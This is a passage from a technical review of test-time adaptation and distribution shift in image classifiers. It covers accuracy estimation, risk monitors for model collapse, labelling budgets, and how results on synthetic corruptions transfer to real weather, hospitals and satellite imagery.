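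where $E$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and $E_{\max}$ its highest possible value. Without the first factor, the formula assumes that the copies behave like independently trained models and that their votes are calibrated. If 70% of them vote "car", the image should show a car 70% of the time. The first factor corrects for overconfidence in a collapsing model, whose predictions concentrate on a few classes. With $D = 0.2$ and $E$ at 80% of its maximum, the estimated error is 39% instead of 20%.

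Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with six adaptation methods at the highest severity. These are the average differences between estimated and true accuracy on each batch, in percentage points:

| Images | Corruptions | Accuracy on source images | Average confidence | AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Separate | 17.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Continual | 14.0 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Separate | 30.0 | 25.4 | 8.6 |
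| CIFAR-100-C | Continual | 22.3 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-C | Separate | 28.7 | 21.7 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Continual | 26.2 | 19.7 | 9.2 |

Average confidence estimates accuracy worst when adaptation fails. With Tent on the continual CIFAR-100-C stream, confidence rose as accuracy fell, so the estimate was off by 58 points, while AETTA's was off by 6.

Some of AETTA's error is unavoidable. If a model's long-run accuracy is 75%, its accuracy on batches of 64 images will differ from that by about 4 points, so even an estimator that always gave 75% would be off by about 4 points. AETTA was not the most accurate estimator in every test. With SoTTA, an adaptation method for noisy streams, its error was 19 points on the continual ImageNet-C stream, while using accuracy on source images as the estimate gave an error of 14 points.

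The correction factor also assumes that each batch contains a varied mix of classes. If a batch contains only two of ten classes in equal numbers and the model labels nearly all of it correctly, $E/E_{\max}$ is about 0.30 and the factor is about 37. A disagreement of 2% then becomes an estimated error of 73%. A drone over a motorway could produce such a batch. The estimate can also be too low. If the model has collapsed and its copies all agree, $D = 0$, so the estimated error is zero however large the factor is.

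### An alarm with a limit on false alarms

An accuracy estimate alone does not determine when a drop is large enough to act on. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) designed an alarm that compares the model's average error since deployment with its error on source images plus a tolerance, usually 5 points.

Without labels, the monitor has to infer the error from low-confidence flags. For any set of predictions,

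$$\text{error} = \text{share flagged} - \text{share flagged but correct} + \text{share wrong but not flagged}.$$

Only the first term can be measured on the stream. For the second, the monitor uses the value measured on 1,000 labelled source images, and it omits the third, which gives a lower bound on the error. Suppose 40% of predictions on the stream are flagged, and 5% of predictions on source images were flagged but correct. The error is then at least 35%. With a source error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold is 15%, so the alarm goes off if the margin for sampling error is below 20 points.

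The bound is valid if the increase in flagged correct predictions from source images to the stream is no larger than the number of errors the flags miss. An overconfident model tends to meet this condition because its flags miss many errors, but the bound becomes loose and the alarm may come late or never. An underconfident model, like the EfficientNet in fog, is more likely to violate the condition and cause a false alarm.

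If the condition holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which Schirmer and colleagues set at 20%. They make no assumption about the type of shift or the adaptation method, but they assume that test images are independent, and neighbouring frames from a drone's camera are strongly related. Checking the condition also requires test labels.

The monitor recalculates its confidence threshold after each update by running the adapted model on the labelled source images. This corrects for changes like the doubling in the first example, but it's less clear that it corrects for changes in ranking, because an update may affect foggy and clear images differently.

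Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. These are the results:

| Stream | Did the error exceed the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | No | None |
| ImageNet-C, strongest Gaussian noise | Yes | Within 25 steps for every method |
| Yearbook portraits from later years | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images from later years (FMoW-Time) | No, though it rose steadily | None |

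They also made Tent collapse on mild noise by using a very high learning rate. The alarm went off soon after the model started giving every image the same label. A simpler monitor, which estimated error as one minus the model's confidence, missed the violations on Yearbook and raised a false alarm for CoTTA on ordinary images.

Confidence did not work for methods that adapt only the final layer, so Schirmer and colleagues had to use the distance between an image's features and the nearest class prototype instead. The main corruption tests used only Gaussian noise and give little indication of how the alarm would behave in fog.

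The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not how quickly the monitor reacts. The monitor can be slow because it averages the error over all batches since deployment. Suppose the error jumps from 10% to 50%, and the monitor should raise an alarm when the average passes 15%. That takes 15 bad batches after 100 good ones, but 129 after 900 good ones, even with every label available and no sampling error. A developer could average over a recent window instead, but would then need a different statistical guarantee.

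### What to do after an alarm

Lee and colleagues reset the model to its original weights when AETTA's last five accuracy estimates were below the previous five, or when an estimate fell below a fixed limit such as 20%. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.7 points across six adaptation methods, compared with 8.7 for resetting whenever the corruption changed. But the gain came almost entirely from Tent (36.8 points) and EATA (48.6), which had been failing. SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA each lost 5 to 6 points because the resets discarded useful adaptation. The first rule triggers a reset after any drop, however small, so chance variation in the estimates may have caused some of the unnecessary resets.

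Freezing the model stops further damage but does not undo earlier damage, so it makes more sense before a collapse than after one. Unlabelled images may not be enough to decide whether to freeze it. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) found that the same CIFAR-100-C images could require different actions when only the structure of the deployment changed. A milder option is to reject some images before the model adapts on them, which *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) calls selective adaptation.

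The system can keep adapting but withhold low-confidence predictions and pass them to a person. This reduces the harm from errors only if wrong predictions still tend to get lower confidence than correct ones, and the confidence threshold has to be recalculated for the adapted model.

Requesting correct labels for a few images can help guide the model's adaptation and check whether the model is working, but the best images to label differ for these two purposes.

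### Spending a small labelling budget

Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, study when to request labels if a person can label one image in only some of the batches. Their method works as follows:

1. Count the low-entropy predictions in the new batch.
2. Compare this count with those of recent batches, and request a label if it is high enough. For a budget of one label per two batches, the cutoff is normally around the median.
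3. Lower the cutoff if the system has spent too few labels so far, and raise it if it has spent too many.
4. Within a chosen batch, label the image whose class probabilities differ most between the current model and a slowly updated average of its past versions.

Huzaifa and colleagues argue that a single label helps more when the model is already adapting stably, so they choose confident batches even though an unsure model appears to need more help. In a confident batch, the image with the largest change is one on which the model has not settled.

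On the continual ImageNet-C stream, WISE-ATTA had an error of 53.3% with one label per batch of 64. EATTA, an earlier method, had 54.6% with the same number of labels, and HILTTA had 53.7% with three labels per batch. The best method without labels, ETA, had 56.9%. When the researchers reset the model before each corruption, WISE-ATTA's advantage over ETA shrank from 3.6 points to 0.4 (51.6% against 52.0%), so labels helped more when errors could build up from one corruption to the next.

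A few labels brought most of the benefit. On ImageNet-R, labelling one image in every fifth batch, or one in every 320 images, lowered a ResNet-50's error from 58.0% to 53.9%. Labelling in 60% of batches did nearly as well as labelling in all of them. The method used more of its labels early in the stream, when the model was least adapted to the new conditions. Accuracy fell sharply when labels arrived late, which would be a problem for a drone whose operator takes several minutes to respond.

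WISE-ATTA's timing rule is not a reliable way to detect model collapse, because a collapsing model can become very confident, and its batches then look like good ones to label. The labelled images also give a biased estimate of accuracy, because the method picks those with unstable predictions. An operator who wants to check the model's accuracy should set aside part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen images.

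### A combined test on one stream

Existing studies each measure part of this process. The table shows what their main results cover:

| Study | Accuracy while adapting | Quality of confidence | False alarms and delay | Recovery after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Yes | Calibration | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Average gain from resets |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Yes | Brier score in one test | Yes | No |
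| Huzaifa and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Average gain from labels |

None of the four reports all of these measures together. The following test is a synthesis of their methods, not a published benchmark.

The stream would start with clear images, move gradually into heavy fog, return to clear air and then switch abruptly to snow. A simulator could render the same scenes in constant clear weather as a control. Researchers would run four systems on each stream: the original model, the model with a monitor, the model with adaptation, and the model with both. Comparing the two monitored systems shows how adaptation affects error detection. They would record five things:

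- **Accuracy** in each stretch of the stream, counting every image. For an object detector, this should include recall.
- **Error ranking**, as the AUROC for errors in each stretch, for the original and the adapted model on the same images.
- **False alarms**, as the share of streams with an alarm before the true error passes the limit. The limit should depend on the error and not on the start of the fog, since a model that adapts well may never need an alarm. With 100 streams and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 points.
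- **Delay**, as the number of images between the true error passing the limit and the alarm, along with the share of streams in which the alarm never comes. The clear stretch at the start should vary in length, because a monitor that averages over the whole stream gets slower with time.
- **Recovery**, as the number of images until accuracy returns to a level fixed in advance, along with the predictions withheld and labels used on the way.

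The test also needs a comparison run with the same number of resets or label requests on a fixed schedule. Regular resets alone can work well, as in the tests by Press and colleagues, so an improvement after an alarm does not prove that the alarm was useful. If the model recovers just as well on the fixed schedule, the monitor has not improved the timing.

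## How far results transfer to real shifts

People who use these benchmarks to choose a system for real fog or a new hospital assume that models which are accurate under controlled shift are also accurate under natural shift, that the best error detectors keep their ranking, and that gains from adaptation carry over. A natural shift comes from how the data were collected, for example in a new region or with a new camera, rather than from editing or simulation. The three assumptions can fail separately, so each needs its own evidence. One reason for caution is that combining detectors looked useful on simulated images but did not beat the infrared detector alone on the DroneVehicle photographs.

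### Effective robustness

A model that does well on clean images usually does well on shifted ones too. To find out whether a technique adds anything beyond this, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\bigr),$$

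where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with clean accuracy $x$. They estimate $\beta$ by fitting a straight line through the results of many ordinary models, after converting each accuracy $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models, one that falls from 80% to 75% and one that falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the fitted line shows that this shift lowers an ordinary model's log-odds by 0.6:

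| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68.7% | +6.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 83.2% | −7.2 points |

Model B is still the better choice of the two, by one point. Effective robustness is useful for judging techniques, and those used to develop model A would be worth trying on a more accurate model.

A technique can also raise effective robustness by lowering clean accuracy, which lowers the accuracy expected on shifted images. A useful technique therefore has to improve both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted images. For example, Taori and colleagues tested models with adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to cause errors. On a set of neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were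 on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Little transfer from corruptions to new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on 38 kinds of corruption and seven natural shifts. The classifiers included 78 ordinary ones, 86 with measures meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. The datasets for natural shifts included ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues built by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's test images, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds.

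Among ordinary models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the natural sets with an $r^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Robustness to corruptions added little predictive power. Among the remaining models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, explaining about 6% of the variance. Several models did much better than expected on corruptions but no better than expected on ImageNetV2.

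Part of the reason may be that effective robustness varied little on ImageNetV2, which makes a correlation hard to find. Even the standouts on natural dataset shifts, which had trained on far more data, exceeded their expected accuracy by only about 1 to 2 points. More data did not always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts, so the lack of variation on ImageNetV2 is probably not the whole explanation.

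*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, gives a more hopeful result. It introduced ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and showed that accuracy on it improved with DeepAugment, a new training method that alters training images synthetically. Taori and colleagues analysed the same models and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies.

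The two results are compatible. Paintings differ from photographs in texture and colour, which synthetic alterations also change, whereas ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs that differ from ImageNet's in ways nobody has fully described. Robustness to controlled shifts seems to transfer when the natural shift changes similar image features. Averaging many corruptions into one score and treating it as a measure of general robustness is therefore risky.

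### Which corruptions predict best

If resemblance matters, the choice of corruptions should matter too. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this with 40 corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They first measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training on one corruption helps with the other.

Suppose training on noise raises a robustness score from 0.4 to 0.8 on noise and from 0.5 to 0.6 on blur. Training on blur raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 on blur and from 0.4 to 0.6 on noise. On blur, noise training then gives 0.1/0.4 = 25% of the gain that blur training gives. On noise, blur training gives 0.2/0.4 = 50% of the gain that noise training gives. The overlap between noise and blur is the average of these two fractions, 0.375.

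Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar overlaps into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. They then drew 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs. For each benchmark, they measured how well the accuracy drops of 21 models correlated with the same models' drops on five natural sets:

| Categories included | Corruptions per category | Average correlation with natural sets |
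|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.748 |

The first three designs have six corruptions each, and the correlation was higher when these were spread over more categories. The average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions so that some categories had many more members than others. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P both averaged about 0.70 or less, but their correlations with results on ImageNetV2 were above 0.85, higher than those of the new designs. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this exception.

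These correlations look far better than the 0.24 from Taori and colleagues, but they measure something else. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, which tends to shrink as models improve. With the line from the earlier example, ordinary models would show these drops:

| Clean accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.2% | 13.8 points |
| 80% | 68.7% | 11.3 points |
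| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 points |

All three models have an effective robustness of zero. If a corruption benchmark produced a similar pattern, the two sets of accuracy drops would correlate almost perfectly, even though no model had any effective robustness. Laugros and colleagues say their models had comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on web images, so some of this effect probably remains.

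The sample is also small. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.88. All the designs used the same models, so comparisons between designs are more reliable than this interval suggests. The advice to cover many categories evenly seems sound, but the expected improvement is modest.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of newer networks, also found that models rank differently on ImageNet-C and on natural shifts. It compared vision transformers trained from scratch, fine-tuned, or trained by distillation, which means learning from another model. On ImageNet-C, the distilled models scored 70.7% to 71.2%, the model trained from scratch 72.2%, and the fine-tuned one 75.5%. The evidence is weak because only one fine-tuned model and one model trained from scratch were tested on ImageNet-C. Completing the training schedule also raised one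 distilled model's score by 6.1 points, more than the gap between any two of the training methods.

### Simulated and real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated corruptions, such as fog, with real ones in driving scenes. They tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. They also tested the models on ACDC, a set of photographs from similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

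| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation between model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy when comparing models, though not for every type of corruption. This is probably too strong, because the correlations are between raw scores. The correlation of 0.759 could arise largely because better models tend to score higher on all images. A fairer test would be whether scores on the corrupted images predict scores under real shifts better than scores on clean Cityscapes images do.

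The results for individual conditions are more informative. General model quality also raised the correlation between synthetic and real fog, yet that correlation was only 0.349, likely because ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. Simulators and the haze formula both account for distance and might do better, but this study did not test them. The low correlation for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

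Results on synthetic snow predicted results on real snow well, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that the two look different to people. The frost corruption, which overlays a semi-transparent photograph of ice on the scene, predicted results on real fog better than synthetic fog did. Visual resemblance therefore does not reliably show whether a simulated shift is a good substitute for a real one. The study does not compare synthetic rain with real rain because ImageNet-C has no rain corruption.

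The results also come from cameras at street level. When a drone looks straight down, all of the ground is at about the same distance, so a fog effect that ignores distance may be more realistic. HazyDet, which contains drone photographs with both real and synthetic haze, could be a starting point for testing this.

### Failure detection in medical scans

Evidence on error detectors under natural shift comes largely from medicine, where hospitals and scanners provide many real shifts. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared detectors for models that outline organs, tumours or lesions. They used six datasets:

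| Dataset | Familiar test cases | Shifted test cases | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, single slices | 313 | 1,252 | Artificial corruptions |
| Brain tumour | 50 | 50 | Low-grade tumours, which were rare in training |
| Heart | 60 | 390 | Scanners from other manufacturers |
| Prostate | 6 | 86 | Other institutions |
| Covid-19 lesions | 39 | 70 | Other institutions |
| Kidney tumour | 122 | 0 | None |

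An outline can be partly right, so Zenk and colleagues measured its quality with the Dice score. This is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. For example, two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 160/200 = 0.8. For AURC, the risk of a prediction is one minus its Dice score against the correct outline.

The best detector overall also used the Dice score. Five separately trained networks outline the same scan, and the confidence is the average Dice score over the ten pairs of outlines. A version that produces the outlines with Monte Carlo dropout came a close second. These two methods ranked consistently across datasets, while the others' ranks varied considerably. For example, a network trained to predict the Dice score directly was often third but did much worse on the Covid-19 and prostate sets.

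Average entropy over all pixels, a common baseline, clearly beat random ranking only on the heart and prostate sets. On the kidney and Covid-19 sets, its AURC was more than 0.1 worse than the best method's. Some of this gap comes from the ensemble's better outlines rather than better ranking.

Zenk and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis distance was the best method on most datasets for identifying scans from a different distribution, but was not among the best for detecting bad outlines. These tasks differ because many scans from a new institution still got good outlines, and the kidney dataset contained bad ones without any deliberate shift.

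Agreement between networks therefore looks like a reasonable first choice for segmentation under both artificial and natural shifts. However, it can miss errors that the networks share. In one kidney scan, all five networks outlined the same wrong region, so the confidence stayed high. It is less clear whether the remaining ranks transfer, because the six datasets differ in organ, scan type and number of training cases as well as in the kind of shift.

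### Chest radiographs at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested error detection on individual diagnoses. They trained two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16, on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on held-out NIH images and on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pairing of a radiograph with a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart.

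The study focuses on positive calls, where the network classifies a finding as present. Between 47% and 66% of these were wrong, depending on the network and the site. One candidate signal of error was a form of confidence, measured as the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold. Another came from heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision. If 90% of the heat falls within a chest region that covers 60% of the image, the map's enrichment is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A low value might suggest that the network relied on something outside the patient's chest.

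These are the AUROC values for separating correct from wrong positive calls by the DenseNet-121:

| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Heat-map enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

Confidence was the best single signal in five of the six combinations of network and site. In the sixth, checking whether the prediction changed when the image was mirrored worked about as well. This agrees with the comparisons on corrupted images, where softmax confidence was also hard to beat. Confidence scored much lower here than the averages of 0.83 to 0.85 that Shin and Kim found, mostly on ImageNet-C, but the move to a new hospital does not explain the gap, since confidence scored only 0.646 on NIH images. It was still useful in Hanoi, where keeping the more confident half of the positive calls lowered the share of wrong ones from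 57% to 42%.

Heat-map enrichment transferred much worse. Chapagai and colleagues fitted a combined error detector on NIH images, where greater enrichment went with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence. The detector therefore gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, greater enrichment went with fewer errors, so the weight had the wrong sign and adding enrichment lowered the AUROC by 0.023. Refitting the weight with local labels made it positive but brought no clear gain.

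Decision thresholds did not transfer either. At NIH, the DenseNet-121 found 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it found only 0.8%, although it still usually ranked patients with edema above those without it (AUROC 0.83). A small set of local labels to reset the thresholds would have helped more than a new monitor.

### How a signal can reverse

Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to a change in which findings the network reported at each hospital, and how often each was wrong. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose enrichment is always 1.8 for finding X and 1.4 for finding Y, and each hospital has 100 positive calls for each finding:

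| | Correct calls for X | Correct calls for Y | AUROC within X or Y | AUROC over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 30 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Hospital 2 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Within either finding, enrichment contains no information about errors. Over all calls, it looks harmful in the first hospital and useful in the second, because it indicates which finding the network reported. The real data show a similar pattern. Within individual findings, the median AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

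The same problem could affect any monitor that applies one rule to all classes, including a rule about the size or colour of a drone detector's boxes. Corruption benchmarks cannot reveal it if every corrupted copy keeps the original's label, because the class frequencies stay the same. Reporting AUROC for each class as well as overall would reveal it.

### Detecting a new region from satellite images

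Satellite models also lose accuracy in new places. *Mission Critical* (2024) cites a study by Benson and Ecker in which models for detecting building damage lost up to 30% of their accuracy at a new disaster site. An operator could try to detect such a change without looking for individual errors.

Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, developed a method called TARDIS for this. It needs the trained model, some familiar images and a collection of unlabelled images from wherever the model is in use:

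1. Run both groups through the model and record the activations of one internal layer.
2. Group all the images into clusters with similar activations.
3. If familiar images make up a large enough share of a cluster, treat the new images in it as familiar. Otherwise treat them as shifted.
4. Train a small classifier on these provisional labels, and use it on later images.

Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on 17 natural splits of two datasets. Seven of them changed the place, time or type of disaster, and ten withheld one class of land cover from training. These are some of the results:

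| Training images | New images | AUROC for detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Floods in Nepal | Floods in the US Midwest | 1.00 |
| Hurricane Matthew | Earthquake in Mexico | 0.94 |
| Santa Rosa wildfire | Woolsey wildfire | 0.93 |
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.89 |
| Nine land-cover classes | Sea or lake | 1.00 |
| Nine land-cover classes | River | 0.81 |
| Nine land-cover classes | Highway | 0.56 |

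In 13 of the 17 cases, the provisional labels worked nearly as well as the true ones. For highways, even the true labels gave an AUROC of only 0.63.

These are good results for shift detection, but they do not show that TARDIS can find errors. A model that never learned the class "highway" gets every highway image wrong, and TARDIS barely detects this. An operator can use a shift alarm to decide when to collect labels from a new region, but needs a different signal to decide which predictions to discard.

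### Adaptation gains on corrupted and natural images

Results on controlled and natural shifts differ most for adaptation. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested its 13 methods on three corrupted datasets at the highest severity and on two datasets with natural changes of style. Office-Home has art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of 65 kinds of everyday objects. DomainNet126 has clip art, paintings, sketches and photographs in 126 classes. For both style datasets, the model was trained on one style and tested on another.

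These are the results for replacing the batch normalisation statistics with those of the test batch:

| Test images | Accuracy without adaptation | Change with new statistics |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | +22.6 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.6% | +10.3 points |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2% | +13.5 points |
| DomainNet126 | 56.7% | +2.3 points |
| Office-Home | 59.8% | Slight loss |

The models for CIFAR-10-C and DomainNet126 started with almost the same accuracy, so the difference in gains is not due to one having more errors to fix. The benchmark's explanation is that the change from photographs to clip art barely moves the means and variances that this method corrects. The network and the number of classes also differ between the two datasets, so the size of the contrast is uncertain, but the Office-Home results show a contrast in the same direction.

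The ranking of methods also changed. T3A adjusts only the final classifier, using a typical feature vector for each class. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 53.6% to 37.7%, but on both natural sets it was the best of the methods that adapt as images arrive. The type of shift may not be the only cause, because the networks for the natural sets had an extra layer that may have given T3A better features.

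Rankings did not transfer even between corrupted datasets. AdaContrast, which trains on the whole test set before predicting, came first of 20 entries on CIFAR-10-C, 13th on ImageNet-C, and first on DomainNet126. Updating over ten passes through the test images helped most online methods on corrupted images, but on natural images several methods gained nothing, including Tent and SAR on DomainNet126.

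These natural gains may be somewhat overstated, because each method's settings were chosen using labels from one task in the same dataset. Huang and colleagues' later tests with CLIP fit the general pattern, since the methods that helped most on corruptions were not the ones that helped most on natural shifts.

Clip art and sketches are natural shifts in that nobody edited the test images, but they are a poor model of how satellite images change from one country to another. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real deployment shifts, has a more relevant task. Its satellite dataset, FMoW-WILDS, has 62 categories of buildings and land use and records each image's year and region. The goal is to do well on later years and equally well across Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Adaptation results on such data should count for more than results on noise or clip art. An average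 over regions would not be enough, because adaptation can raise the average while harming some images, as Tent's losses on the worst group in Waterbirds show.

### Why natural shifts behave differently

A controlled shift usually changes one thing, while a move to a new place changes many. The three groups of hospitals in the study by Chapagai and colleagues differ in at least these ways:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
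|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs taken from the front | 38% | 84% | 0% |
| Median age of patients | 48 | 62 | 52 |
| Radiographs showing an enlarged heart | 2.5% | 31% | 10% |
| Source of labels | Text of medical reports | Agreement of 3 or 5 radiologists | Agreement of 5 radiologists |

The Stanford ages and viewing directions come from the 202 radiographs with records, and the Hanoi ages from 468. Nobody can tell from these data how much each difference contributed. The networks' average diagnostic AUROC was higher in Hanoi than at NIH, for example 0.893 against 0.829 for the DenseNet-121. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels helped, so a natural shift can make a model look better without making it more reliable.

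Changes that are harmless alone can cause errors together. The classifier from earlier examples answers "car" when a feature $u$ is above zero, and an ordinary car has $u = 1.0$. If fog lowers $u$ by 0.6, the result is 0.4 and the classifier is still correct. The same is true if cars in a new region are smaller and this lowers $u$ by 0.6. But a small car in fog has $u = -0.2$, and the classifier calls it a truck. Separate tests of fog and of the new region would have shown no errors.

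Class frequencies can change a score even if the images of each class stay the same. A model that is right on 90% of cars and 60% of trucks has an accuracy of 84% when one in five vehicles is a truck, and 66% when four in five are. Changing the model's features would not be appropriate here.

New regions also contain unfamiliar objects, such as the highways in the TARDIS test, and adaptation does not add the missing classes. Corrupted copies of familiar photographs never include such objects, even when the distortions are as strange as those in LAION-C.

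### A direct test with matched images

The studies above mostly compare different datasets, so they cannot isolate the effect of simulation. A more direct test would use simulated and real versions of the same conditions. The following design is a proposal, not a published benchmark:

1. Photograph a set of places in clear weather and in real fog, from the same positions and with the same camera, and label both sets.
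2. Add simulated fog to the clear photographs. Match its density to the measured visibility on the foggy days, not to any model's accuracy.
3. Run the same models, error detectors and adaptation methods on the clear, simulated and real images.
4. Rank the models by effective robustness, the detectors by AUROC for errors, and the adaptation methods by their gain in accuracy.
5. Calculate Kendall's $\tau$ between the simulated and real rankings, separately for each of the three.

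The traffic will differ between clear and foggy days. Researchers could reweight the real images so that each class is as common as in the simulated set, and report $\tau$ with and without the weights. If the weights raise $\tau$, differences in class frequency explain part of the mismatch. A second set from a different city would show how well the results transfer when the place changes as well as the weather.

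The simulated ranking also has to beat the clean one. Suppose four models have these accuracies:

| Model | Clear | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 66% |
| B | 84% | 58% | 70% |
| C | 88% | 70% | 75% |
| D | 92% | 74% | 81% |

Five of the six pairs of models keep their order between simulated and real fog, and one swaps, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The models' order on clear images exactly matches their order in real fog ($\tau$ = 1), so testing in simulated fog made the choice of model slightly worse.

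Random variation limits how high $\tau$ can go. Splitting the real images in half and comparing the two rankings gives a rough estimate of the limit. If $\tau$ between the halves is only 0.7, a simulated ranking that reaches 0.65 matches the real ranking nearly as well as another set of real photographs of that size would.

The test also needs many models. With six detectors, the number in MDS-A, the agreement is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at most one of the 15 pairs changes order. With 16 models, $\tau$ has to exceed about 0.36, and with 40 about 0.22. The models should also come from different families, since results from 40 versions of one network would be weak evidence of how other networks behave.
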